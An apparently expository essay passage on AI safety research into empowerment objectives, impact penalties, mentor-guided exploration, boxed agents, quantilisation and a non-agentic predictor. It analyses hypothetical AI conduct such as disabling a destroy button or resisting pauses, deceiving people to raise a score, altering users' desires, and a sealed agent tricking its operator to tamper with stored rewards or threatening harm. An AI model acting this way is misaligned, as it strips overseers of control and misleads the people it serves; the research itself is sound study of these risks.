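An AI could also raise someone's future empowerment by changing what they want. One commenter wrote that, to make a person richer from Tuesday onwards, the AI could spend Monday either gathering resources for them or brainwashing them to want power more. The commenter was unsure how the formula would favour the first. Steiner feared that the AI would erase whatever values he started with and leave him wanting only power.

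Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people could enrich them more efficiently by creating wealth for them than by making them better earners. People's minds might eventually become the limit on their power, and the AI would then have a reason to change those minds, but Cannell expects such changes to be in people's long-term interest. Cannell also denies that the AI would have any incentive to alter a person's long-term goals.

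Whether an AI gains by changing what a person wants depends on which measure of the person's options it maximises. Strict empowerment ignores habits, so the AI gains nothing from such a change at a single moment, but it does over a longer period, because a person who prefers saving will have more options later than one who spends. Effective empowerment takes habits into account, which gives the AI a more immediate reason to interfere. Someone who drinks tea every morning has no effective empowerment over breakfast, but if the AI got them to choose between tea and coffee at random, they would have one bit.

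Another commenter proposed a more extreme solution, in which the AI forces a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the output to determine the fate of the universe. If the person can press any of 1,024 buttons, and each leads to a different but unpredictable future, they have 10 bits of empowerment but don't know what they are choosing. In a partial answer to this problem, Cannell's post、notes that anyone could, in principle, type the digits that unlock a fortune in cryptocurrency, and that a sensible measure should not count this as wealth they already have. A measure that counted only outcomes people could knowingly bring about would assign the box no empowerment, but it would require a good model of what people know and can work out.

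### Recognising the person

The AI also has to find the people in its model of the world and keep track of them as they change. One commenter tried to imagine spending a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle and had no idea what that would involve. The commenter doubted that an AI's ordinary concept of empowerment would extend any better to strange futures. JenniferRM worried about an AI that kept people half-preserved and mutilated because they still met its definition of a person.

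Cannell answers that such an outcome would be a failure to recognise a person's future self, not a flaw in empowerment. A selfish AI would face the same problem, since it has to identify its own future self to protect it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an AI might identify its own future self using facts about its program that have no counterpart in a human body.

The definition could matter a great deal. Cannell expects an altruistic AI to favour *uploading*, copying a person's mind into a computer, because an uploaded person could think faster and live longer. Whether this empowers someone or kills them depends on whether the copy is the same person, which the formula for empowerment can't determine. Cannell also says an AI might favour having fewer biological humans, and that one built to empower a few particular people might try to end reproduction.

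## Protecting the options of many people at once

An assistant rewarded for one person's options isn't penalized for reducing someone else's. A hospital robot could clear a doctor's path by pushing a trolley against a patient's door. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) observed that earlier work on empowerment had assumed a single person. They built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds, to see what happens when there are two. A later revision of the paper calls this reduction in a bystander's options *bystander disempowerment* and also tests assistants that pursue the user's goal.

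### Measuring a bystander's loss

The measure compares the bystander's effective empowerment under two policies for the assistant. Write $J_B(\pi)$ for its total over time, with discounting, when the assistant follows policy π. The bystander's loss is

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A),$$

where $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy for comparison. If $D_B$ is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander.

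A theorem gives a condition that guarantees a loss. Suppose that some actions help the user and cost the bystander at least δ bits each. Let η be the number of extra times the assistant takes such actions, compared with the reference policy and with later ones discounted. Let ε be the most that the rest of the assistant's behaviour could give back to the bystander. Then

$$D_B \ge \eta\,\delta - \varepsilon.$$

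If the assistant makes ten extra trade-offs that each take 0.5 bits from the bystander, and its other effects give back at most 3 bits, the bystander loses at least 2 bits. This is little more than arithmetic, because anyone who knew η and ε would already know most of what the assistant does. But it does show that the harm depends on the assistant's policy as well as on the layout. A corridor that the assistant could block doesn't harm the bystander unless the assistant blocks it.

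### What happened on the grid

Each world is a 5 × 5 grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The two people take the shortest route to their goals. The assistant learns by reinforcement learning. At every step it is rewarded either for the user's empowerment three steps ahead or for helping the user towards their goal. Neither reward includes the bystander. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities, and the table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

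| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without having a body on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| The same, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the objectives in the first two rows could be due to chance, but those in the last two are too large. The goal-pursuing assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. The researchers suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander wanders at random, so freezing them brought less benefit.

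Greater ability sometimes reduced harm. An empowerment maximiser that could move any box harmed bystanders less often than one that had to stand beside a box to move it, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way. The original paper drew a lesson about objectives that ignore people's goals, but these results suggest a wider problem, since an assistant that pursued the user's goal did at least as much harm.

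The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by boxes, and the assistant left them there because the user's goal never appeared in that cell.

Whether the second case counts as harm depends on the reference policy. The researchers compared against an assistant that acts at random, which would sometimes free the bystander by accident. But compared with having no assistant, leaving the box alone takes nothing away. A random assistant that can freeze people will also sometimes freeze the bystander, which lowers the baseline and may partly explain the 27 per cent.

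The percentages apply only to these random grids, not to homes or hospitals. The generator always put the user where boxes could trap them. The bystander never adapted to the assistant, and the empowerment estimate assumed that everyone moved at random after the first step, so it ignored where people were heading.

The researchers also tried rewarding an assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell. Another weakness of a plain sum is that two people with 2 bits each score the same as one person with 4 bits and another with none.

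### One person's power

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham have designed an objective that treats those two cases differently. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they chose formulas to produce the behaviour they wanted from an AI, which they call the robot. They derived most of the formulas from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026).

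They start with goals. A goal $g$ is a set of states in which a person would consider it attained. The robot doesn't try to learn which goal a person has, but it needs a model of how the person would act if they had each one. The person's capability to attain $g$ from state $s$ is

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

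and zero if the world ends without the goal. This is the probability of success, discounted for delay. With $\gamma_h$ = 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to attain in ten steps counts as 0.90. The idea is related to attainable utility preservation, a method that discourages an agent from changing how well it could pursue other goals, but here the goals are people's.

The axioms require, among other things, that capability can be calculated one step at a time and that outcomes common to two situations don't affect which is better. These conditions imply that capability is an average over next states, possibly after rescaling, but they don't determine the rescaling. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest version.

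The next formula combines all of one person's goals into their power, measured in bits:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

Here the axioms do more of the work:

- If goals have no special names, and goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect the comparison, power must depend on a sum with one term per goal.
- If making a likely goal more likely is worth more than doing the same for an unlikely one, each term must curve upwards.
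- If an equal delay to every goal leaves the ranking of situations unchanged, each term must be a power of $C$, with an exponent ζ above 1.
- If the power a person has in two unrelated situations adds up, the sum must go inside a logarithm.

Suppose a person has four possible goals and ζ = 2, leaving aside delay and the goal of keeping things as they are. If they can attain whichever goal they choose, the sum is 4 and their power is 2 bits. If every attempt has an even chance of success, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and their power is zero. If one of the four comes about at random whatever they do, the sum is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 and their power is −2 bits. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly because it makes the values for full control and pure chance symmetric. Their full definition always counts the present state as an attained goal, which adds 1 to each sum and rules out negative values. The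 first two cases then give 2.32 bits and 1 bit.

Unlike empowerment, this measure can fall when a person gets more options. Suppose someone with $k$ options picks the right one with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, where β measures how careful they are. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the measure is 1.80 bits for 5 options, 2.40 for 19 and 1.51 for 100. This robot would therefore offer about 19 options, whereas an empowerment maximiser would offer all 100.

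### Everyone's power, now and later

The score for a whole population is

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where ξ sets the aversion to inequality. The most unusual axiom behind it is *disempowerment focus*, which requires that adding a person with unlimited power leaves the score unchanged. The formula also requires that equal delays don't affect the ranking, along with either a preference for equality or a limit on how far one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

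The 2026 axioms allow any ξ above zero, and the 2025 paper uses ξ = 1. At that value, if two people have 2 bits each, their combined score is $-\log_2(\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = 1$. If one has 4 bits and the other none, the total is still 4 bits, but their combined score is $-\log_2(\tfrac1{16}+1)$, or about −0.09.

Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. If two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can justify taking the other's bit. But this protection fails when more people benefit. With three people at 1 bit each, the score rises if one loses everything and the other two each end up with more than 2 bits. By the general rule that Heitzig and Potham prove, protecting one person's last bit against a million beneficiaries who start with 1 bit each requires a ξ of about 20. At that value, the score depends almost entirely on the least powerful people.

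The formula also gives bad results if the number of people can change. Each person with limited power adds a positive term to the sum, which lowers the score. If a third person with 2 bits joins the first pair, the score falls from 1 to 0.42, and if the newcomer has no power, as a baby might, it falls to −0.58. A robot maximising this score would have a reason to discourage births, and if the dead dropped out of the sum, a death would raise the score. The theory avoids this by assuming a fixed set of people, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions of population ethics will arise on a large scale.

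The last aggregation covers time and uncertainty:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big].$$

Here $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor, η sets its aversion to uneven power over time, and ρ sets its aversion to uncertainty. The axioms allow three families of formula for time and three for uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham choose the families that favour steady and predictable power, which is a value judgement rather than a theorem. With ρ = 1, the objective becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a reward of $-2^{-\eta P}$ at each step. If η is also 1, the equal pair gives a reward of −0.5 per step and the unequal pair gives −1.06.

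### Maximising softly

The robot chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is the long-term score it expects after that action, so it sometimes takes an action with a lower score. At $\beta_r = 5$, it is 32 times as likely to choose an action as one whose score is lower by 1. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to always taking the highest-scoring action because the model may be wrong and the measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, which an exact maximiser might drive to extremes.

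Softness is a serious problem in a large population. Suppose a thousand people have 2 bits each and the robot could permanently reduce one person to zero. With ξ, η and ρ all at 1, this would lower the long-term score by only 0.0043 bits. At $\beta_r$ = 5, the robot would leave the person alone only 1.5 per cent more often than it would reduce them to zero.

Making the harmless choice a thousand times as likely as the harmful one would take a $\beta_r$ of about 2,300, which would make choices that affect everyone practically deterministic. Raising ξ to 5 at the original $\beta_r$ would make the harmless choice about 34 times as likely, but that is still too risky for a robot that often has the opportunity to do harm. Parameters that suit one person on a grid therefore can't simply be reused for a town.

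### Orders, confirmation and off switches

Heitzig and Potham argue that the robot would follow instructions, because people have more power when they know how it will respond. Suppose the robot can do task A or task B, the person might want either, and there are two buttons. The values below again exclude the present state as a goal and use ζ = 2.

| What the robot does | Person's power |
|---|---|
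| Does task A without asking | 0 bits |
| Responds to the buttons but doesn't label them, so the person has to guess | −1 bit |
| Labels the buttons and binds itself to obey them | 1 bit |

For one fully rational person, an exactly maximising robot provably can't do better than to commit in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway, because the person can then plan around that policy.

The robot might also check an order before carrying it out. If the person makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time and $\gamma_h$ = 0.99, their capability is 0.891 when the robot obeys at once, 0.964 when it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 when it asks for two, so the robot asks once. In this example, the robot cares only about present power and has already committed to obeying after the last confirmation.

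Without that commitment, the robot would score each action only by the states that follow. Carrying out an irreversible order often leaves a person with fewer options, so a far-sighted robot would have a reason to delay it. This is a milder form of the problem with an AI that never lets anyone light their last match.

The result on whether the robot accepts correction is more mixed. In the model, a person might pause the robot temporarily or destroy it. The robot usually enables the pause button, because being able to pause it gives the person one more option, and disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently end its help.

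The more people rely on the robot, the less willing it is to be paused. Heitzig and Potham take a case where a person can attain 100 goals with the robot running and 90 with it paused. The robot then enables the pause button if it expects a pause in fewer than about one step in 11. By the same formula, if the person could attain only 10 goals with it paused, the limit would be about one step in 800.

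In the model, the pause button also has no value as a way for people to correct a mistaken robot. A robot that wrongly believed it was helping would disable the button by the same calculation.

### Protection that people might not want

The objective can lead a robot to restrict a person for their own good. In an example from the 2025 supplement, a robot can offer someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. The person can attain about 100 goals while awake and one in a coma, and the robot's discount factor is 0.99. The robot provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it at any step is below about one in a million. Few people would object to withholding the pill, but the same reasoning applies to other dangerous or irreversible choices, including some that people make after careful thought.

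The robot might also deceive people. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who can each cooperate or defect. Each does best to cooperate if the other defects. If their beliefs about each other are correct, one is certain to reach their goal and the other has a one-in-three chance. If the robot makes each believe that the other will defect, both cooperate and each has a three-in-four chance. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the score rises from −3.32 to −1.83, so the robot prefers the deception. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other and what they do.

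The robot is also predicted, less formally, to follow helpful social norms and avoid irreversible changes to the world. It would usually split resources evenly, but not always. For example, if power rises with the square of a person's resources and there is one unit to share, the robot would give it all to one person.

The 2025 paper tested the approach in one small grid world, where a locked door separated a person from most of the cells. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This was a fair test of whether the formula can produce helpful behaviour, but with only one person in the world, it could not test how the objective protects one person from another.

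### What the robot has to get right

In a seminar talk with the same title as the 2025 paper, Heitzig said that an agent fully maximising the measure would be guaranteed not to disempower humanity, but only relative to its world model and this definition of power. A robot that overestimated what its new medicine could do would calculate that it was empowering people while it harmed them. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce convenient but inaccurate world models, and call for independent researchers to attack the whole approach.

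A robot's errors about people matter as much as its errors about things. The robot that offered 19 options to a person with β = 3 would offer only two if it wrongly thought β was 1. If it overestimated how often people make mistakes, it could also withhold dangerous tools from careful people.

The list of possible goals is another weak point. If 1,024 shades of paint count as separate goals, a prisoner who is given a pot of each and can choose reliably among them gets 10 bits, while one given an unlocked door to two places outside gets 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in many more variations than others, and suggest treating every state of the world as a goal instead. That removes the separate list, but the score then depends on how finely the world model divides up states.

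The objective also gives the robot reasons to protect itself and places no direct limit on the robot's power. In one of the 2025 examples, the robot opens boxes of switches that control parts of the world. It gives a person the switches whose labels the person can read, but keeps most of the switches because handing over the unreadable ones would only delay opening the next box. It ends up with more power than the person without seeking power for itself. To discourage dependence on the robot, Heitzig and Potham propose making it assume that, at some small rate, it may break down or start minimising people's power.

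Telling a language model to follow the idea may not be enough. In an online comment, Heitzig describes instructing a bot based on Claude Opus 4.6 "to increase (not to maximize!)" human empowerment, but the bot kept telling people that it was trying to maximise it. He doubts that anyone can adequately verify the safety of a system that has learned how to make its decisions. He would rather program the decision step by hand. It would first reject any action with more than a small chance of reducing people's combined power, then choose among the rest on other grounds. That would remove the incentive to keep raising the score, but the screening would still depend on the world model and on how the designers measure power.

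## Limits on what an intrinsic objective can make an agent do

Heitzig's hand-written decision step would restrict an agent whatever its objective. Several other safeguards also limit an agent's actions without changing its objective. Caps and decaying weights do this for a curiosity bonus, but only by keeping it small relative to the task reward, so they don't help when curiosity or control is the agent's only objective.

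### Penalising changes in ability

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), a method for preventing damage that designers forgot to forbid. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, which can be random. The agent earns its task reward $R$, minus a penalty for changing how well it could pursue those goals:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

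$Q_i(s,a)$ is the return the agent could get from auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 to it if it waits. A shortcut would break a vase that the second goal requires, reducing that goal's value to zero. The total change is 6 out of 20, so at λ = 0.67, Turner's default on small grids, the penalty for the shortcut is 0.20 units of task reward. Picking up a master key would raise the values to 14, 9 and 7. The penalty for that change of 10 out of 20 is 0.34, because gains in ability count as well as losses.

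Attainable utility preservation (AUP) works against an option-maximiser's incentive, because POWER averages the best values an agent could get across many goals and AUP penalises changes in the same kind of value. An older idea was to penalise empowerment itself, but Turner objects that the result would change abruptly with the choice of horizon. Such a penalty would also count a switch that can black out a million homes as only one bit of empowerment.

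*Relative reachability*, a method from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. It ignores states the agent makes easier to reach. The method needs a reachability estimate for every pair of states, so a world with a million states requires a trillion estimates.

Turner compared the two methods on five small grids. In three of them, the agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its off-switch. In the fourth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back. In the fifth, it had to leave alone a pallet moving towards a person. The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions, although five were enough.

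| Version | Grids it failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability | Off-switch, vase |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Vase |
| AUP, counting only losses | Off-switch |
| AUP, without looking several steps ahead | Off-switch |
| Full AUP | None |

The failures with the pallet and the vase come from the choice of baseline, the situation with which the agent compares its action. An agent that uses the starting state as its baseline treats the pallet's ordinary movement as a change and stops it. An agent that uses a world where it never acted collects its reward for saving the vase and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken in that world. Full AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

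The penalty has to count gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals. Shutdown would reduce every auxiliary value to zero, so disabling the off-switch improves the agent's ability to pursue all of them, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize this. The agent also has to look several steps ahead. If it could still disable the switch on the next step, disabling it now seems to gain only one step's worth of reward. Compared with being off, the gain is 250 steps' worth at Turner's discount factor of 0.996.

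Turner and colleagues then tried AUP in SafeLife, a game in which cells on a large grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned rewards for building or clearing patterns, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells that did not affect its reward. They used a single auxiliary goal, the output of a network that compressed views of the game into one number.

| Task | Green-cell damage, compared with an agent without the penalty | Reward, compared with the same agent |
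|---|---|---|
| Building, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Clearing | About 75% | Similar |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

These results are encouraging but uneven. A simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state protected the green cells better in two of the tasks, but the agent given that penalty usually earned no reward where new cells appeared at random.

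The penalty weight, λ, is hard to set. In SafeLife, the AUP agent grew more cautious as λ increased, then stopped moving. On the small grids, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, because finishing ended all its other options and the penalty for that exceeded the reward of 1. Turner suggests starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

That advice assumes the agent has a task. Suppose designers applied the penalty to an empowerment maximiser that could make a person on the grid obey it, and that this control added 3.70 bits at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gains would total about 370 bits, but the penalty would apply only once, because the next comparison starts from the agent's new position. If control over the person doubled all the agent's auxiliary values, λ would have to exceed about 370 to deter it. At that weight,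 the penalty for any action that changed those values by 1 per cent would equal one step's empowerment on open ground, and the agent would hardly move.

AUP also measures only what the agent itself could do. The agent might hurt someone without affecting any of its auxiliary values, or build a second machine to act on its behalf. Turner writes that the thesis does not offer a reliable way to prevent AI from seeking power.

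### Letting a mentor explore

An agent can avoid damage only if it knows what its actions do, and trying them to find out can destroy it. Cohen and colleagues proved that agents that explore enough to become optimal everywhere end up destroyed or incapacitated. They also designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to someone else.

Mentee has beliefs about how its world works and how its mentor chooses actions. At each step, it estimates how many bits of information it would gain by letting the mentor act for various lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Information gain affects when Mentee asks for help but isn't part of its reward, so Mentee has no reason to seek more of it.

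Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of handing over control falls towards zero and its expected reward eventually at least matches what the mentor could get from the same position. The first result holds because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and if it kept handing over control, it would learn an unlimited number of bits. The second holds because Mentee comes to predict accurately what following the mentor would bring, so it would detect if its own plans were doing worse. The proof assumes that Mentee's hypotheses include the true world and how the mentor actually chooses actions, and that Mentee doesn't plan further and further ahead as it ages.

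Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on the 10 × 10 grid where their three asymptotically optimal agents had all fallen into traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over about 7 per cent of its steps to the mentor and got more reward than the mentor or the other three agents.

Mentee's exploration is safe, but when it acts on its own, it may misjudge an unfamiliar situation and do something fatal. Letting the mentor veto actions would make Mentee safer, provided the mentor recognised the danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because they would never think of them. Mentee's design also does not fix a bad objective. If designers rewarded Mentee for empowerment, it could learn from a careful mentor how people behave and use that knowledge to control them.

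### Short episodes in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines a mentor with limits on what an agent can gain from the outside world. The agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI maximizes only its total reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to zero, so by the time BoMAI could affect anything outside, it has no more reward to gain from doing so.

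At the start of each episode, BoMAI calculates how many bits of information it expects to gain if a human mentor chooses all its actions. It multiplies this number by a constant to get the probability that the mentor takes over for that episode. With a constant of 0.1, an expected gain of 3 bits gives a 30 per cent chance. The expected sum of the squares of these probabilities is finite, so the chance of the mentor taking over exceeds any fixed level, such as 10 per cent, in only a finite number of episodes. In the long run, BoMAI gets at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

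The sealed room isn't quite enough, because the computer stores the rewards in its memory. BoMAI might come to believe that its true reward is whatever that memory ends up containing, and if nobody has ever tampered with the memory, nothing in its experience can show that this is wrong. BoMAI could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the stored rewards.

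Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each additional memory cell multiplies a model's initial weight by β, a number below 1. At β = 0.5, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of its weight. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens, unless it is a model in which BoMAI's actions change the outside world and thereby BoMAI's current reward.

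If every sufficiently accurate model of the second kind needs more memory than the true one, BoMAI provably stops using such models eventually, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches zero. BoMAI then has no reason to seek power outside the room. This is an exception to instrumental convergence, but it depends on that unproven assumption about memory, on a room that lets no information out, and on a computer that nobody has tampered with. The proof also doesn't cover how BoMAI behaves before it has learned enough, and no computer could run BoMAI, since it has to simulate the whole world many times.

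Even a BoMAI that worked as intended would have an incentive to persuade the operator that a wrong answer was right. Cohen and colleagues think people could find such errors by asking it in a later episode to criticise its earlier proposal. They are more concerned that BoMAI might threaten to cause harm in the outside world unless the operator gave it a high reward. They answer that BoMAI can act there only through the operator, who could prevent the harm by leaving and doing nothing. But an operator who trusted a flawed medical treatment could still harm people by using it, and BoMAI would have no incentive to prevent this.

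A similar box would work better for some intrinsic objectives than for others. An agent rewarded for compression progress within each episode would have no reason to build telescopes, but it might still spend the episode encrypting zeros. An empowerment maximiser's horizon would have to end with the episode, because if the formula counted what the agent could bring about after the door opened, the agent would again have a reason to gain influence outside.

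### Choosing from the better actions

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed *quantilisation* as an alternative to maximising. Designers first choose a base distribution of actions that they consider fairly safe, such as what a person might do in the same position. The agent ranks these actions by how well they serve its objective, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one at random from those in proportion to its base probability. No action can then be more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any harm $c$ that is never negative,

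$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the plans a person might try would give the agent control over other people, and that these plans score highest for empowerment.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of a controlling plan |
|---|---|
| From the base distribution | 1 in 10,000 |
| From the best 10 per cent | 1 in 1,000 |
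| From the best 1 per cent | 1 in 100 |
| The best plan | Certain |

The bound holds even for kinds of harm nobody thought of, and the designers don't have to define harm. It also holds no matter how far the dangerous plans outscore the others. Under a rule like Heitzig and Potham's soft policy, a device that earns a billion bits would almost certainly be chosen, but a quantiliser uses only its rank.

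The protection weakens as the agent makes more choices. An agent that makes 1,000 separate choices, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a controlling plan, has a 63 per cent chance of choosing at least one. Designers could instead have it choose a single plan for its whole life, but they would then need a base distribution of complete plans that was already safe.

The main difficulty is choosing that distribution. Random movements of a robot's joints are mostly harmless, but even the best tenth of them are mostly useless. A distribution that imitates people gives better plans but includes whatever harm people do. It also limits what the agent can achieve, because finding a plan that people would choose only once in a billion times requires a $q$ so small that the bound offers almost no protection.

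### A predictor that doesn't experiment

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes not building an agent at all. It argues that loss of control requires a system with intelligence, goals of its own and ways of acting on the world. The proposed *Scientist AI* would be intelligent but have no goals, and would only answer questions, giving its answers as probabilities. One part would generate theories to explain a set of data, favouring short theories that fit well. Another would combine the theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

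Like Scientist AI, an agent that seeks compression progress looks for short explanations, but it also chooses what to observe. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, so it could not improve its results by encrypting zeros or taking over telescopes.

But science needs new data. Bengio and colleagues would train a network to propose experiments, with a higher probability for those expected to provide more information about the competing theories. A filter would reject dangerous proposals, and people would decide whether to run the rest. The network would favor informative experiments, as the knowledge-seeking agent does, so crashing a power grid might still rank highly. Safety would depend on the filter and on the people deciding which experiments to run.

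Predicting probably cannot be kept so separate from acting either, because people act on predictions. If a trusted system forecast a run on a bank, customers might withdraw their money, and if it forecast calm, they might not. Either forecast would be correct, so the system would in effect choose what happened. A system whose objective was accurate forecasts over many years would also have an incentive to make the world more predictable, as a surprise minimiser would.

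Bengio and colleagues acknowledge both dangers. They would keep the effects of the system's answers out of its training objective, and would ask it what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That prevents the system from choosing between forecasts, but makes the answer less useful to a bank that intends to publish it. They also accept that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, following the advice and reporting the result.

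Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a more formal argument about the predictor alone. They sort all possible predictors into bands by their training error and prove that

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C \times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C$ is a limit on the factor by which training can increase that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

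Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors, all making dangerous answers look safe. They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Both expectations rest on arguments rather than measurements, and most of the disagreement is likely to be about $C$. Being able to plan might help a network predict people who plan, so training could favour networks that contain a planner. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network might hide such a planner, but argue that the planner would either show up in the system's explanations or have to keep making a pattern of errors that training penalises.

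One example shows the limits of a rule against rewarding consequences. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent makes itself true, so a predictor could use its forecasts to push the number towards a target. The formal version of the rule requires forecasts on either side of zero to mirror each other. This prevents the predictor from steering the number to 10 from both directions, but it could still hold the number near zero.

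The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the predictor. The last omission matters because companies want agents. Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that, in the short term, a non-agentic predictor could improve the guardrails that companies already place around agents they don't trust. The predictor would estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that likelihood was too high.

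Bengio and colleagues say such a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. People also have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but say an imperfect one is enough for their predictor because its training doesn't optimise against the definition. An empowerment maximiser behind the same guardrail would optimise against the definition, since any harmful plan it missed could give the agent more control.
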